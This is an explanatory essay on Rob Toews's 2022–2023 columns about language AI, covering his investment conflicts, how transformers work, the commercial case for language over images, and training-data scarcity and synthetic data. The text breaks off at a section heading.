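# Rob Toews's 2022–2023 essays on language AI and the future of large language models

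## Who is Rob Toews, and what did his essays set out to show?

Rob Toews is a partner at Radical Ventures, a Toronto venture capital firm that invests in artificial intelligence companies, and he writes a regular column on AI for Forbes. In a series of columns in 2022 and 2023, he argued that AI would matter most in language, both commercially and scientifically, and tried to predict how large language models would change. These models are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables them to write and answer questions. The best-known product built on them is ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. Toews began the series about nine months before that release and continued it through the boom that followed.

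Toews worked in consulting, government and self-driving cars before he invested in AI. According to Radical Ventures' profile, *Rob Toews*, he earned a first degree from Stanford and degrees in law and business from Harvard, and started his career at the consultancy Bain & Company. He then worked on autonomous-vehicle policy in the Obama White House and helped lead the strategy team at Zoox, a self-driving car company that Amazon later bought for $1.3 billion. From 2019 to 2021, according to NFX's *Investing Profile*, he was a principal at the venture firm Highland Capital Partners, where he ran AI investments. Radical then hired him as its first partner in the San Francisco Bay Area, as The Logic reported in *Radical Ventures expands to San Francisco with new partner*. He therefore wrote about the industry while choosing companies in it to fund, and his interview with Joshi (2022) for the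 podcast episode *Investing in AI startups, Large Language Models, Robotics, Future of Generative AI* covered both jobs.

### The columns

This account of the columns relies largely on excerpts and summaries that Toews's firm, Radical, published on its blog, so Radical's editors chose most of the passages. Seven columns matter for the argument.

- **February 2022.** In *Language Is The Next Great Frontier In AI*, Toews argued that no sophisticated AI can exist without mastery of language, and that a new network design, the transformer, had at last brought that mastery within reach.
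- **Spring 2022.** In the second part, *A Wave Of Billion-Dollar Language AI Startups Is Coming*, he went through young companies in search, translation, call centers and healthcare that he expected to turn the research into billions of dollars of value.
- **September 2022.** He made four predictions about text-to-image AI, software that draws a picture from a written description; in the one that Radical Ventures' *Generative AI and the Evolution of Ideas* reprints, he held that the best business uses were still undiscovered.
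- **November 2022.** He put his thesis into a title: *The Biggest Opportunity In Generative AI Is Language, Not Images*.
- **December 2022.** His ten forecasts for the coming year, which the firm summarized in Radical Ventures' *10 AI predictions for 2023*, included the release of OpenAI's GPT-4 and the first signs of a shortage of text to train on.
- **February 2023.** In *The Next Generation Of Large Language Models*, he looked past ChatGPT to models that would generate their own training data, look up outside information and use only part of their network at a time.
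- **September 2023.** In *Transformers Revolutionized AI. What Will Replace Them?*, he asked what might succeed the design he had celebrated in the first column.

The columns build on one another. If language is central to intelligence, and a technical breakthrough has made it tractable, then companies that sell language technology should do very well, and later models should fix the faults of the first ones. The commercial claim is a bet on markets, while the last is a set of engineering forecasts that other people were soon making too. *ChatGPT Alternative Solutions* (Alipour, Pendar and Roy, 2024), a survey from the software company SAP, proposes three directions for future research: models that generate their own training data, models that validate their own information, and sparse networks of specialized parts. The survey does not cite Toews, so either his column had spread or the ideas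 were already common by then.

### How a language model works

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Alipour and colleagues describe the task as predicting coming or missing tokens, a token being the unit of text that a model reads and writes, usually a word or part of a word. (A model might handle "unbelievable" as "un", "believ" and "able".) Given the opening "The capital of France is", the model puts a number on every token in its vocabulary, and a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris". To produce text, the software picks a token from that distribution, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these single predictions:

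P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it.

A language model computes its predictions through a long chain of simple arithmetic. The results depend on the model's parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. These start out random, so the model's first predictions are random too. GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model from which ChatGPT descends, has 175 billion parameters, which take up 350 gigabytes of storage.

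Pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, improves them. The training software takes a passage from a large collection of text, has the network predict each token from the ones before it, and compares each prediction with the actual next token. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct token. A probability of 0.25 gives a penalty of about 1.39, a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69, and a probability of 1 gives zero. The software then works out which direction of change in each parameter would have lowered the penalty, moves each parameter slightly in that direction, and goes on to the next batch of text. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct answers. This is called self-supervised learning, and in his second column Toews named it and the transformer as the two breakthroughs behind the recent progress.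 The supply of text became a worry because a method that needs no human labels can use as much writing as anyone can collect.

A newly pretrained network continues text, which is not the same as answering a question. Alipour and colleagues describe three further steps that OpenAI used for GPT-3.5, the version behind the first ChatGPT. First, OpenAI trained the model on examples of good answers written by people. Next, people ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt from best to worst, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings. Finally, the language model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the language model's parameters toward higher scores.

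### Why the transformer displaced recurrent networks

Toews gave most of the credit for the new abilities to the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in the 2017 paper "Attention Is All You Need". In his February 2022 column, he explained that the best earlier systems, recurrent neural networks, processed text one word at a time. A recurrent network keeps a running summary of what it has read and updates it at each word, so each update has to wait for the previous one to finish. Toews wrote that the transformer makes language processing "parallelized", meaning that it analyzes all the tokens of a text at the same time.

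The mechanism that allows this is attention. For each token the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query of one token with the keys of the others to get a score for how much each of them matters, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values as the token's new representation. In the usual notation, with the queries, keys and values stacked into tables Q, K and V, and d the length of a key:

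Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

In the sentence "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too big", the network can give "it" a representation that draws heavily on "trophy". Within a layer, the result at one position doesn't depend on the result at another, so graphics chips, which do thousands of multiplications at once, can process the whole passage in parallel. This makes it possible to train a network with far more parameters on far more text in the same number of weeks.

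This account is correct but incomplete. The speed gain applies to training and to reading a prompt; when a transformer writes, it still produces one token at a time. Another advantage is that attention connects the first word of a passage directly to the hundredth, while in a recurrent network the first word's contribution has to survive ninety-nine updates to get there. In September 2023, Toews pointed out that the transformer, which was designed for translation, was also advancing computer vision, robotics and computational biology.

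### Before and after ChatGPT

When the first column appeared, language models were mostly of interest to developers. GPT-3 had been available since 2020 through an API, which lets other programs send it requests, and Toews had to persuade readers that GPT-3 worked. His examples were answers to medical questions, memos on running board meetings, poems, and articles in which a model analyzed its own limits while posing as a human observer. By the following autumn, public attention had shifted to DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, which could turn a sentence into an image. Toews thought that most people used them out of novelty and curiosity.

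Other investors were also looking at text. In a discussion published by the venture firm Greylock in September 2022, one speaker expected models to help with code, prose, proteins, videos and slides, but said long texts were difficult because systems of the time could handle only a few thousand tokens. Language models also had serious doubters. Three weeks before ChatGPT's release, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Fortune (2022) that the models had absorbed human bias from their training data, that they would make misinformation cheap for troll farms to produce, and that the money and talent going into them might do more good elsewhere. This last objection applies directly to Toews, whose business was investing in the technology.

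ChatGPT then reached a million users in five days and 100 million in two months. The model behind it was a refinement of what developers already had, and it had obvious weaknesses. It sometimes gave fluent but false answers, a fault known as hallucination, and it had no internet access, so it could draw only on its training and on what the user typed. After the release, Toews no longer had to argue that language models mattered, and instead argued that the public was looking at an early version. In December he called the excitement over ChatGPT a "mere prelude" to the reception of GPT-4, according to Radical Ventures. He called ChatGPT a "mere stepping stone" in the opening of his February 2023 essay, which survives in a Lifeboat Foundation repost titled *The Next Generation Of Large Language Models*. He also reminded newcomers there that people in the field had seen this coming since GPT-2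 in 2019.

### The investor's stake

Toews's firm, Radical Ventures, had a financial stake in companies his columns featured. It was a founding investor in Cohere, a Toronto company that builds language models and sells access to them, and Radical's managing partner, Jordan Jacobs, had encouraged the founders to start the company. Radical's blog ran an excerpt from the first column below an editor's note on Cohere's new $125 million funding round, in which Radical had taken part. The second column featured Cohere again, along with two other Radical investments: BirchAI, which automates the work of healthcare contact centers, and Twelve Labs, which makes video searchable. Radical had announced its investment in Twelve Labs only weeks earlier. Zonebourse's *Rob Toews* lists him as a board member of Twelve Labs and of Birch Technologies.

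The sums have grown since. In September 2026, Cohere agreed to merge with the German firm Aleph Alpha in a deal reported at $20 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*). The day before, Radical had announced a new fund with well over $1 billion already committed. Scott (2026), in *Radical Ventures launches Canada’s largest VC fund with $1-billion USD first close*, named Cohere among Radical's investments.

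None of this makes the arguments wrong. Anyone can check whether transformers process tokens in parallel or whether usable text is running short. His firm's investments matter more for the claims that nobody could check at the time, especially how large the market would be and how soon it would arrive, and for his choice of companies as examples. When Toews calls Cohere's founders "highly pedigreed", he is describing people his firm had backed from the start. Radical did disclose the holdings in its posts. Its excerpt of the startup column consists almost entirely of passages on its own three companies, but the full column covered more and drew on outsiders such as Richard Socher, the founder of the search company You.com. The excerpt therefore probably makes the column look more promotional than it was.

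His positions also don't line up neatly with his holdings. In spring 2022 Toews reported that Cohere was shifting from models that write text to models that analyze existing text, but by November he was calling language the biggest opportunity in generative AI, the branch that produces new material. He warned that training data will run out, which would not help promote a company that trains language models. His later investments do fit the essays. NFX lists him as a founding investor and director of the model developer Reka, a director of Writer, which sells language AI to businesses, and a board observer at DatologyAI, which curates training data. He evidently believed what he wrote, and each of these investments gave him more to lose if he was wrong.

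## Was language the biggest opportunity in generative AI?

Toews gave his reasons for ranking language above images in two columns published earlier in 2022. In February he called language "the cornerstone of human intelligence", and in the spring he wrote that it has "foundational importance throughout society and the economy". If he is right on both points, a machine that reads and writes can be useful in almost any business, including those with little need for a machine that draws pictures.

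Toews also drew a much stronger conclusion from the first premise: "No sophisticated AI can exist without mastery of language." This claim is about the nature of intelligence, and it could be false even if language products outsold everything else.

### Does intelligence need language?

Toews asserted without argument that language is central to human intelligence. There is some evidence against the broad version of this claim. People who have lost most of their language to a stroke can often still do arithmetic or play chess, and crows solve puzzles without language. Language clearly does let people pass on what they have learned, and writing has stored an enormous amount of knowledge in a form that machines can read. That is probably a better reason for starting with text than anything about the human mind.

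Even if the premise is true, it doesn't follow that machines must take the same route. The newsletter that carried Toews's February column also reported that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had trained a program to control superheated plasma inside a fusion reactor. The program learned through trial and reward, a method called reinforcement learning, and didn't need to master language. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, are also counterexamples. Toews could reply that these systems are narrow and that by "sophisticated" he meant as versatile as a person. That would make his claim more plausible, but also partly true by definition, since a system that couldn't follow a conversation would fail any test of general human ability.

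The commercial claim depends instead on customers paying more for words than for pictures. The widespread use of language doesn't guarantee that, because people mostly talk and write for free. The missing premise is that much work with text is expensive labor that a machine could take over. Kevin Terrell, the head of BirchAI, supplied that premise in the spring column, telling Toews that the technology could automate dialogue and document work that used to require highly trained employees.

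### The case for pictures, as Toews saw it

Toews had considered the uses of text-to-image AI before he ranked it behind language. In a September 2022 column, which Radical Ventures excerpted, he called advertising the obvious use, since it is visual and funds Google and Facebook. Kraft Heinz was already experimenting with DALL-E 2 for its ads. Toews hoped for something more meaningful than "simply more advertising". He put the global market for fine art at $65 billion and saw more modest demand in book covers, posters and wallpaper. Stock photography was a smaller market, but he thought image models threatened the existence of Getty Images and Shutterstock. In the longer term, he expected the models to help design cars, furniture, clothes and buildings.

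Toews was unsure who would make money from image generation. He thought casual use by hobbyists would not sustain large companies. OpenAI and Midjourney sold general-purpose image models and left their customers to find uses for them, and Toews wondered whether a specialized product, such as a design tool for carmakers, might be worth more. He also asked how a company could keep an advantage when anyone could download Stable Diffusion, including its parameters, for free. A year later he predicted that Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, would shut down in 2024. It did not, and Toews (2024) marked the forecast wrong in *How Accurate Were Our 2024 AI Predictions?*

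Companies that sell text generation can lose their advantage as easily as those that sell image generation, because free language models also exist and competition has pushed prices down. Toews's preference for language therefore has to rest on the size of the demand for it.

### The bets of spring 2022

The Radical-backed companies in the spring column were quite different bets. BirchAI sold to health insurers and to makers of drugs and medical devices, while Cohere could sell to developers in any industry. Twelve Labs, the video-search company, is hard to count as a bet on language because, although its users type words, most of the difficulty is in analyzing the video. Its chief executive, Jae Lee, called large networks for video "the obvious next step", and Toews agreed that AI combining several kinds of data would be central to the field.

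Cohere's turn toward analyzing text does not fit well with the November thesis about generation. The models were classifiers, which sort existing text for uses such as customer support, content moderation and search. Perhaps Toews valued language technology in either form and adopted the word "generative" when it became common. The distinction matters much less now, because a model that writes text can also sort messages. But the column suggests that in the spring he had not yet identified generating text as the part that would sell.

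Cohere has done well since. *The Rise of the NeoLab*, a 2026 survey of new AI laboratories by Rosenberg and Kotite, two of Toews's partners at Radical, lists it among the companies that have raised at least $1 billion in a single round since the start of 2025. It also still lists Twelve Labs among Radical's companies. But investors valued Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, at $965 billion in May 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), far more than the reported $20 billion for Cohere's merger with Aleph Alpha. Rosenberg and Kotite put the total funding of the leading laboratories at nearly $400 billion, against $7 billion for model companies that sell mainly to businesses. The wave of startups Toews expected did come, but most of the money went to a few companies that build general-purpose models.

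### What customers paid for

Measured by revenue, language has been the biggest opportunity by a wide margin so far. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to its stock-market filing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Four such quarters would bring in $68 billion, more than Toews's figure for the whole fine-art market. In July, Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, put the combined recurring revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI at about $100 billion a year.

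Video products earn far less. Kling, the video generator of the Chinese company Kuaishou, had revenue of more than 850 million yuan (about $130 million) in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechNode's *Kuaishou’s Kling AI revenue tops RMB850 million in Q2* (2026). That was more than triple its revenue a year earlier, but only about a ninetieth of Anthropic's in the same quarter. Kling's growth may also have stalled, as brokers expected no increase in the third quarter, according to DoNews' *可灵增速放缓、高管离职、母公司转亏*. The same article reported that a rival from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has reached nearly 95% of the Chinese short-drama industry. Kling is therefore only one part of the video market, but even ten businesses of its size would together earn little more than a tenth of what Anthropic does.

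Some of the uses Toews suggested did find customers. *快手三季报B面* (2026), from the Chinese business site 每经网, describes Kling's customers as businesses and professional creators who make films, short dramas, advertisements and games. On Kuaishou's own platform, daily spending on AI-made advertising clips rose 20% in a year.

His doubt about hobbyists also held up. OpenAI's Sora app, which let people insert themselves into short AI-made videos, appeared in September 2025 and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had. By January, downloads had fallen 45%, and in March OpenAI said it would close the app, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). A plan for Disney to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and license its characters collapsed at the same time. Sacra's *Why Sora failed* estimates that the app had about five million monthly users while OpenAI was spending $15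 million a day on generating video. By that estimate, a ten-second clip cost about $1.30, and video takes roughly a hundred times the computing power of text. This cost gap is a strong argument for language, independent of how central language is to the economy. Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications, told employees that the company was pausing its "side quests" to concentrate on coding and business users, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026).

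The comparison is imperfect because ChatGPT subscriptions cover both text and image generation, so some of OpenAI's revenue comes from images. Revenue also isn't profit. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, mainly because it had to buy expensive computing power at short notice. Nolan reported that it also lost about $600 million of revenue to price cuts and discounts between the two quarters. Toews had predicted this kind of pressure for image models.

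### Code was the surprise

Much of this money came from computer code, which is not on the list of industries that Radical gave for the spring 2022 column. In June 2026, Toews wrote in *5 More AI Predictions For The Year 2030* that Anthropic's revenue growth came mainly from demand for AI coding. The company's annualized revenue (current sales scaled up to a full year) had grown from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion. Toews praised the company's "maniacal focus" and contrasted it with OpenAI's spread of projects, beginning with video.

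The public figures for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, only partly support him. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that the tool's annualized revenue was over $2.5 billion, more than double the level at the start of the year (quoted in Willison 2026). Claude Code therefore accounted for at most $1.25 billion of the roughly $9 billion in January. But programmers also use Claude through other companies' tools, so coding's true share is larger. Brookhart and colleagues also credit Claude Code with Anthropic's lead.

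It seems fair to count code as language, since it is text and a model learns to write it by predicting tokens. Toews was right that text would outsell pictures, but his argument from the place of ordinary language in human life explains only part of the reason. Code has a commercial advantage over ordinary prose because a computer can run it and check whether it works. Welch (2026), in *Themes in AI to Watch in 2026*, points out that reinforcement learning does well on problems with verifiable answers. A developer can therefore train a model on millions of programming tasks with automatic marking, which nobody can do for a memo to a company's board.

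Toews also predicted that the terms "large language model" and "LLM" would become less common in 2024, and at the end of that year he marked the prediction wrong. Researchers still use the name for systems that also work with pictures, sometimes adding an M for "multimodal". This continued use is weak evidence that language has stayed at the center of the field, since names often stay the same after the things they describe have changed.

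### The world-model objection

Text leaves out a great deal. People seldom write down how far a cup is from the edge of a table, because anyone in the room can see it. Several companies have concluded that models trained on text will hit a ceiling, Rosenberg and Kotite report, and that machines will get past it only by learning from video, sensors and physical interaction. These companies are building world models. Instead of the next token, a world model estimates the next state of an environment, for instance from its present state and an action:

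P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Here s is the state, such as a table with a cup on it, and a is the action, such as a push. A robot with a good model of this kind could predict before pushing that the cup would fall. If the companies are right, language is the wrong foundation for much of what people want machines to do, and the biggest opportunity may be in physical work.

Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who co-founded World Labs, is a leading advocate of this view. She argues that spatial intelligence, the ability to perceive and act in three-dimensional space, is as basic to human thought as language, and that language models lack a grounding in the physical world. Li is also a scientific partner at Radical, Toews's firm, which has invested in both World Labs and the language-model company Cohere. Her colleague Welch expected world models to become a central focus in 2026, especially in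 gaming, entertainment and robotics, and pointed to Marble, World Labs' generator of 3D scenes.

Tests from late 2026 show that leading models do have trouble seeing. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with perception than with text. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classifies 8,573 failures by 24 models on questions about pictures. Errors of perception made up 53% of them, and errors of abstract reasoning only 5%. Most of the rest came from missing what a picture implies but doesn't show directly. In an example from Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), three leading models were asked whether the chains on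 a horse-drawn plough were bearing its weight. The chains are taut, but each model answered on all three attempts that they hung slack.

These percentages are shares of the errors, not error rates. The five best models in Kelly and colleagues' test answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, even though the test's designers had deliberately looked for questions on which a failure would be surprising. Poor vision also doesn't look like a fixed limit. In *TuringSpace* (2026), where models had to solve visual puzzles by clicking and dragging, misjudged depth was the leading cause of failure for every model. But GPT-6 Astra failed only 97 of 375 attempts while Gemini 4 Argon failed 153, and fewer perception errors accounted for 39 of the 56-failure difference.

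*FlowBench* (2026) is even harder to reconcile with the objection. On questions about which objects in a scene are closer together or further to the left, GPT-6 Astra was right 94.2% of the time and people 87.2%. On questions about whether objects count as near, the model led by 14.3 points. The people and the models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is only indicative. But the models had no explicit 3D input or special geometry module, and additions like these would seem necessary if there were a ceiling on language models.

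None of this shows that text alone is enough. GPT-6 Astra and its rivals learn from images too, so the leading laboratories have already accepted the objection to relying only on text. It is still unclear whether they can keep adding pictures and video to what is basically a language model, or whether machines that act in the physical world will need a different design. The researcher who writes as alexiglad, in *The Future of Multimodal Does not Involve Text*, expects text to drop out altogether. Investors have so far put far more money into extending language models, but OpenAI has not abandoned the search for a different design. When it closed Sora, it kept the research team working on simulating the world for robots.

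## Is training data running out, and can models make their own?

Developers have improved language models mostly by training them on more text, but the supply of human-written text is limited. In December 2022, Toews predicted that developers would start to run out of it in 2023. In a passage that Radical Ventures excerpted, he compared data to oil because both are finite, and he thought the problem was most pressing for language models. Two months later, he forecast that the next models would generate their own training data, which would be one way around the shortage.

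### How Toews graded himself

At the end of 2023, Toews (2023) marked the data prediction "Correct" in *How Accurate Were Our 2023 AI Predictions?* because "we are much closer to running out" than a year earlier. He added that leading researchers knew about the problem and were working on it.

That isn't enough to support the verdict. A finite resource in use gets closer to running out every year, so by this test the prediction would have come true in any year, whether developers had used 1% of the world's text or 90%. Toews gave better evidence in the same article for his prediction that research building on AlphaFold would surge, noting that citations had risen from about 6,850 to about 12,800. For text, he could have given the share already used or the price developers were paying for more. He also offered no evidence that text had become scarce, which is another way to read "start running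 out". "Too early to tell" would have been a fairer mark.

### Why a larger model needs more text

A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and a longer course of training. The number of arithmetic operations in a training run, C, is roughly six times the number of parameters, N, multiplied by the number of training tokens, D:

C ≈ 6ND

Doubling either a model's parameters or its training text doubles the cost of training. Until 2022 most developers spent extra money on parameters, following research from 2020 which implied that a developer with ten times the budget should make the model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much text.

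Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, checked this advice by training more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted the results to a formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the average penalty for wrong predictions. E is the part that no model can remove, since nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The second term shrinks as the model gets more parameters, and the third shrinks as it gets more text. A, B, α and β are constants the researchers estimated from their runs. If the supply of text stops growing, data limits scaling because the third term stays the same however large the model becomes.

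DeepMind researchers found that the best way to use more computing power is to increase a model's parameters and its training tokens at about the same rate. With four times the computing power, the model should be twice as large and trained on twice as much text. In practice this comes to about 20 tokens per parameter. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. To test the rule, the researchers used the same amount of computing power to train Chinchilla, which was a quarter of the size, on over four times as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on a broad set of exam questions, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

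The sum for Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters, and for a model with a trillion, is:

70 billion × 20 = 1.4 trillion tokens

1 trillion × 20 = 20 trillion tokens

Hoffmann and colleagues projected that the larger model would need 21.2 trillion tokens. It would need about 200 times as much computing power as Chinchilla, since it would have about 14 times as many parameters and training tokens. By the same rule, GPT-3 should have been trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, but it was trained on only 300 billion.

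Developers have since moved away from the 20-to-1 ratio, mostly by using more text. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, the ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget and nothing more. A company with millions of users also pays for every answer, and a small model costs less to run, so many companies deliberately "overtrain" small models on far more text than the rule recommends. (Sparse models, which use only part of their network for each token, complicate the sum further.)

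### How much text is there?

The best-known estimates come from the research group Epoch AI and have changed a great deal. In 2022, Epoch estimated that there were about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and expected developers to have used all of it by 2024. By those figures, a trillion-parameter model would have needed twice as much high-quality text as existed, so Toews's prediction was reasonable when he made it.

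Six months after Toews marked the prediction correct, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues raised Epoch's estimate to about 300 trillion tokens in *Will we run out of data?* (2024), with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They gave two main reasons. Other researchers had shown that carefully filtered web pages could train a model better than books and scientific papers, which increased the stock of good text about fivefold. Others had found that a model can train on the same text several times without much loss, which raised the estimate by another factor of two to five. Together, these corrections multiply the old figure by 10 to 25.

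The trillion-parameter model would need only a fifteenth of the new total. Even so, Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to use up the stock between 2026 and 2032 (an 80% interval), because training sets were growing so quickly. The stock would run out sooner if developers overtrained their models, meaning they used more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. It would last until 2027 at five times the recommended amount, and only until 2025 at a hundred times. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the same size as Chinchilla, was already at ten times. That is roughly 14 trillion tokens, more than Epoch's first estimate of all the good text in the world.

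The limit may therefore be arriving about now, some years after Toews said it had begun to. But the 300 trillion tokens cover only public text written by people, not images, video or private messages. Epoch thought companies were unlikely to use private messages at scale for legal reasons. Interconnects makes a related distinction in *We aren't running out of training data*, arguing that only openly available data is getting scarce. A laboratory that can pay publishers for a license is less limited than a university group that relies on free web pages.

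Running out of text would also be less drastic than the comparison with oil suggests. Developers can keep adding parameters without adding text. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that this could bring gains equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in computing power before the gains levelled off, as they must under Hoffmann's formula. They expected that developers would need new methods after 2030 and that investment in them would probably produce some. An Epoch researcher commenting on *Announcing Epoch's dashboard of key trends and figures* had been even less worried, expecting machine-written text and more efficient learning to make up for the shortage, but admitted that this was based more on intuition than on rigorous research.

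### A model that learns from its own answers

A language model can produce more text, but it's much less obvious why it should learn anything from that text, which comes from parameters it already has. Four months before Toews's February 2023 essay, *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) reported an experiment that partly answers this question. The experiment used PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, and sets of questions without the answers.

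For each question, the model wrote 32 separate solutions, reasoning step by step, with some randomness in the choice of tokens so that the solutions differed. One question asked what a family spends at a restaurant on a $10 appetizer and four $20 main courses, with a 20% tip. Two of the solutions shown in the paper reach the correct total of $108. A third takes the tip on the main courses alone, leaves the appetizer out of the bill and arrives at $96. The researchers' software counted the final answers and picked the most common one:

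ỹ = the answer y that the largest number of the 32 solutions reach

It then discarded every solution that ended in a different answer. The researchers put the remaining solutions into four formats, some with the reasoning and some with only the result, and trained the model further on them, a step called fine-tuning.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the model's accuracy with a single attempt rose from 56.5% to 73.5%. When it made 32 attempts and took a vote, accuracy rose from 74.4% to 82.1%. So after training, one attempt did nearly as well as 32 had before. This helps explain the improvement, since the model could already find the right answer much of the time and training made it do so more reliably. Most of the benefit depended on the written reasoning. When Huang and colleagues trained the model on the answers alone, single-attempt accuracy reached only 61.6%.

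However, the paper notes that the winning answer is "not necessarily a correct answer". On GSM8K, answers that more solutions agreed on were more often right, and wrong winners tended to have few solutions behind them, so they added little to the training set. But voting removes only mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next. If a model regularly left the appetizer out of the bill, most of its solutions would agree on $96, and training on them would reinforce the mistake. Voting also requires answers that software can compare, so it couldn't pick a winner from thirty-two essays on the causes of the First World War.

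The experiment also did little about the shortage of text. The fine-tuning ran for 10,000 steps of 32 examples each, and no solution could exceed 256 tokens, so the model learned from at most 82 million tokens of its own writing. Chinchilla's pretraining used about 17,000 times as many. People had also written the questions. When the model made up its own questions from ten real examples, its single-attempt accuracy still improved, to 66.2%, but clearly by less than with the human-written questions.

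### Model collapse

The main objection to synthetic data is that errors and omissions build up when each model learns from the one before, which researchers call model collapse. Suppose an unusual expression occurs in one sentence out of a thousand, and a model learns from a thousand sentences and then reproduces the frequencies it found. The chance that the expression is missing from its sample is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it is missing, the model never writes it, and a second model trained only on the first one's output can never learn it. Common expressions survive and rare ones drop out, so each generation writes more uniformly than the last.

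Real language models do more than copy frequencies, but Huang and colleagues saw a hint of the same narrowing after a single round of fine-tuning. Voting then worked best when the model chose its tokens considerably more randomly than before. They believed this was because training had made its output less varied. The model's accuracy still rose, so less variety isn't always harmful.

The usual reply is that developers don't have to train a model only on the output of earlier models. If half of each new training set in the example came from the original human text, the rare expression would have about a 39% chance of reappearing in each generation from that half alone, so no loss would be permanent. A second remedy is to check what the model writes and throw out the mistakes. Checking adds information the model didn't have, such as whether a program runs. But it can't restore what has been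 lost, and a filter that mostly keeps typical answers will speed up the loss of unusual ones. Mixing in human text therefore seems the more basic protection, so developers would still need that text after using all of it once.

### Synthetic text for pretraining

The largest recent efforts keep that link to human writing. BeyondWeb, a method that DatologyAI introduced in August 2025, uses a language model to rephrase existing web documents instead of writing new ones from scratch. Ari Morcos, who runs DatologyAI, described the lessons from building it in *Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (2025). DatologyAI is a Radical company where Toews is a board observer. Its business is curating data, so a shortage of good text is a selling point for it.

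His findings are more critical of synthetic data than one might expect from someone who sells it. Training on a model's continuations of web documents was little better than repeating the originals. Most other synthetic datasets stopped helping after tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, and variety kept the gains going. Style also mattered somewhat. People mainly use language models through conversation, which makes up less than 5% of web text, and adding more of it helped up to a point.

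*BeyondWeb* (2025) compares the method with Nemotron-Synth, the strongest rival dataset in its tests. Averaged over 14 tasks, models trained on BeyondWeb scored 3.1 percentage points higher at 1 billion parameters, 2.0 points at 3 billion and 2.6 points at 8 billion. These gains are useful and don't shrink steadily as models grow, but 8 billion parameters is small for a language model. A rephrasing model of 3 billion parameters did almost as well as one of 8 billion, which may be the more interesting result. If synthetic text worked only by passing on a stronger model's knowledge, the size of the rephraser should matter more.

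In BeyondWeb, one model still writes training data for another, whereas Toews forecast models that would generate their own. Yang's (2026) Stanford doctoral thesis, *Continually Self-Improving AI*, comes closer to that. In one chapter, a model generates new text from a fixed collection of human text and trains on the result to improve its basic pretraining abilities, without help from a ready-made chatbot model. Another chapter expands small, specialized collections of documents, which normally teach a model very little, into more varied synthetic text so that the model can learn their contents. Yang calls the thesis "a small step". It aims to reduce the dependence on human data, though the model still needs human text to start from.

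### Answers that a computer can check

In mathematics and programming, a program can test the model's solutions, which works better than the vote. The model again writes many solutions, but reinforcement learning rewards only those that pass the test, and training makes the reasoning behind them more likely. If 20 of 32 solutions agree on a wrong answer and 3 reach the right one, Huang's method would train the model on the 20, while reinforcement learning would favor the 3.

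These attempts are training data that the model has produced for itself, and a reliable checker can keep mistakes from growing with the supply. But if all 32 solutions are wrong, they all earn zero and the model learns nothing, and a program can pass a badly designed test without doing its job. Somebody also has to supply the problems. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, made this point in May 2026, according to the episode notes of Redpoint Ventures' *Unsupervised Learning with Jacob Effron*. He said language models are short of data for reinforcement learning in a way that game-playing programs never were. A Go program can play against itself indefinitely, and the rules determine who wins.

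It therefore matters how far skills learned this way carry over to other work. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues wrote that synthetic data had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow areas such as mathematics and coding. Vinyals thought training in those areas generalized surprisingly well. On the same podcast in April 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described work to extend reinforcement learning to longer tasks and harder-to-check ones.

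### Did progress slow down?

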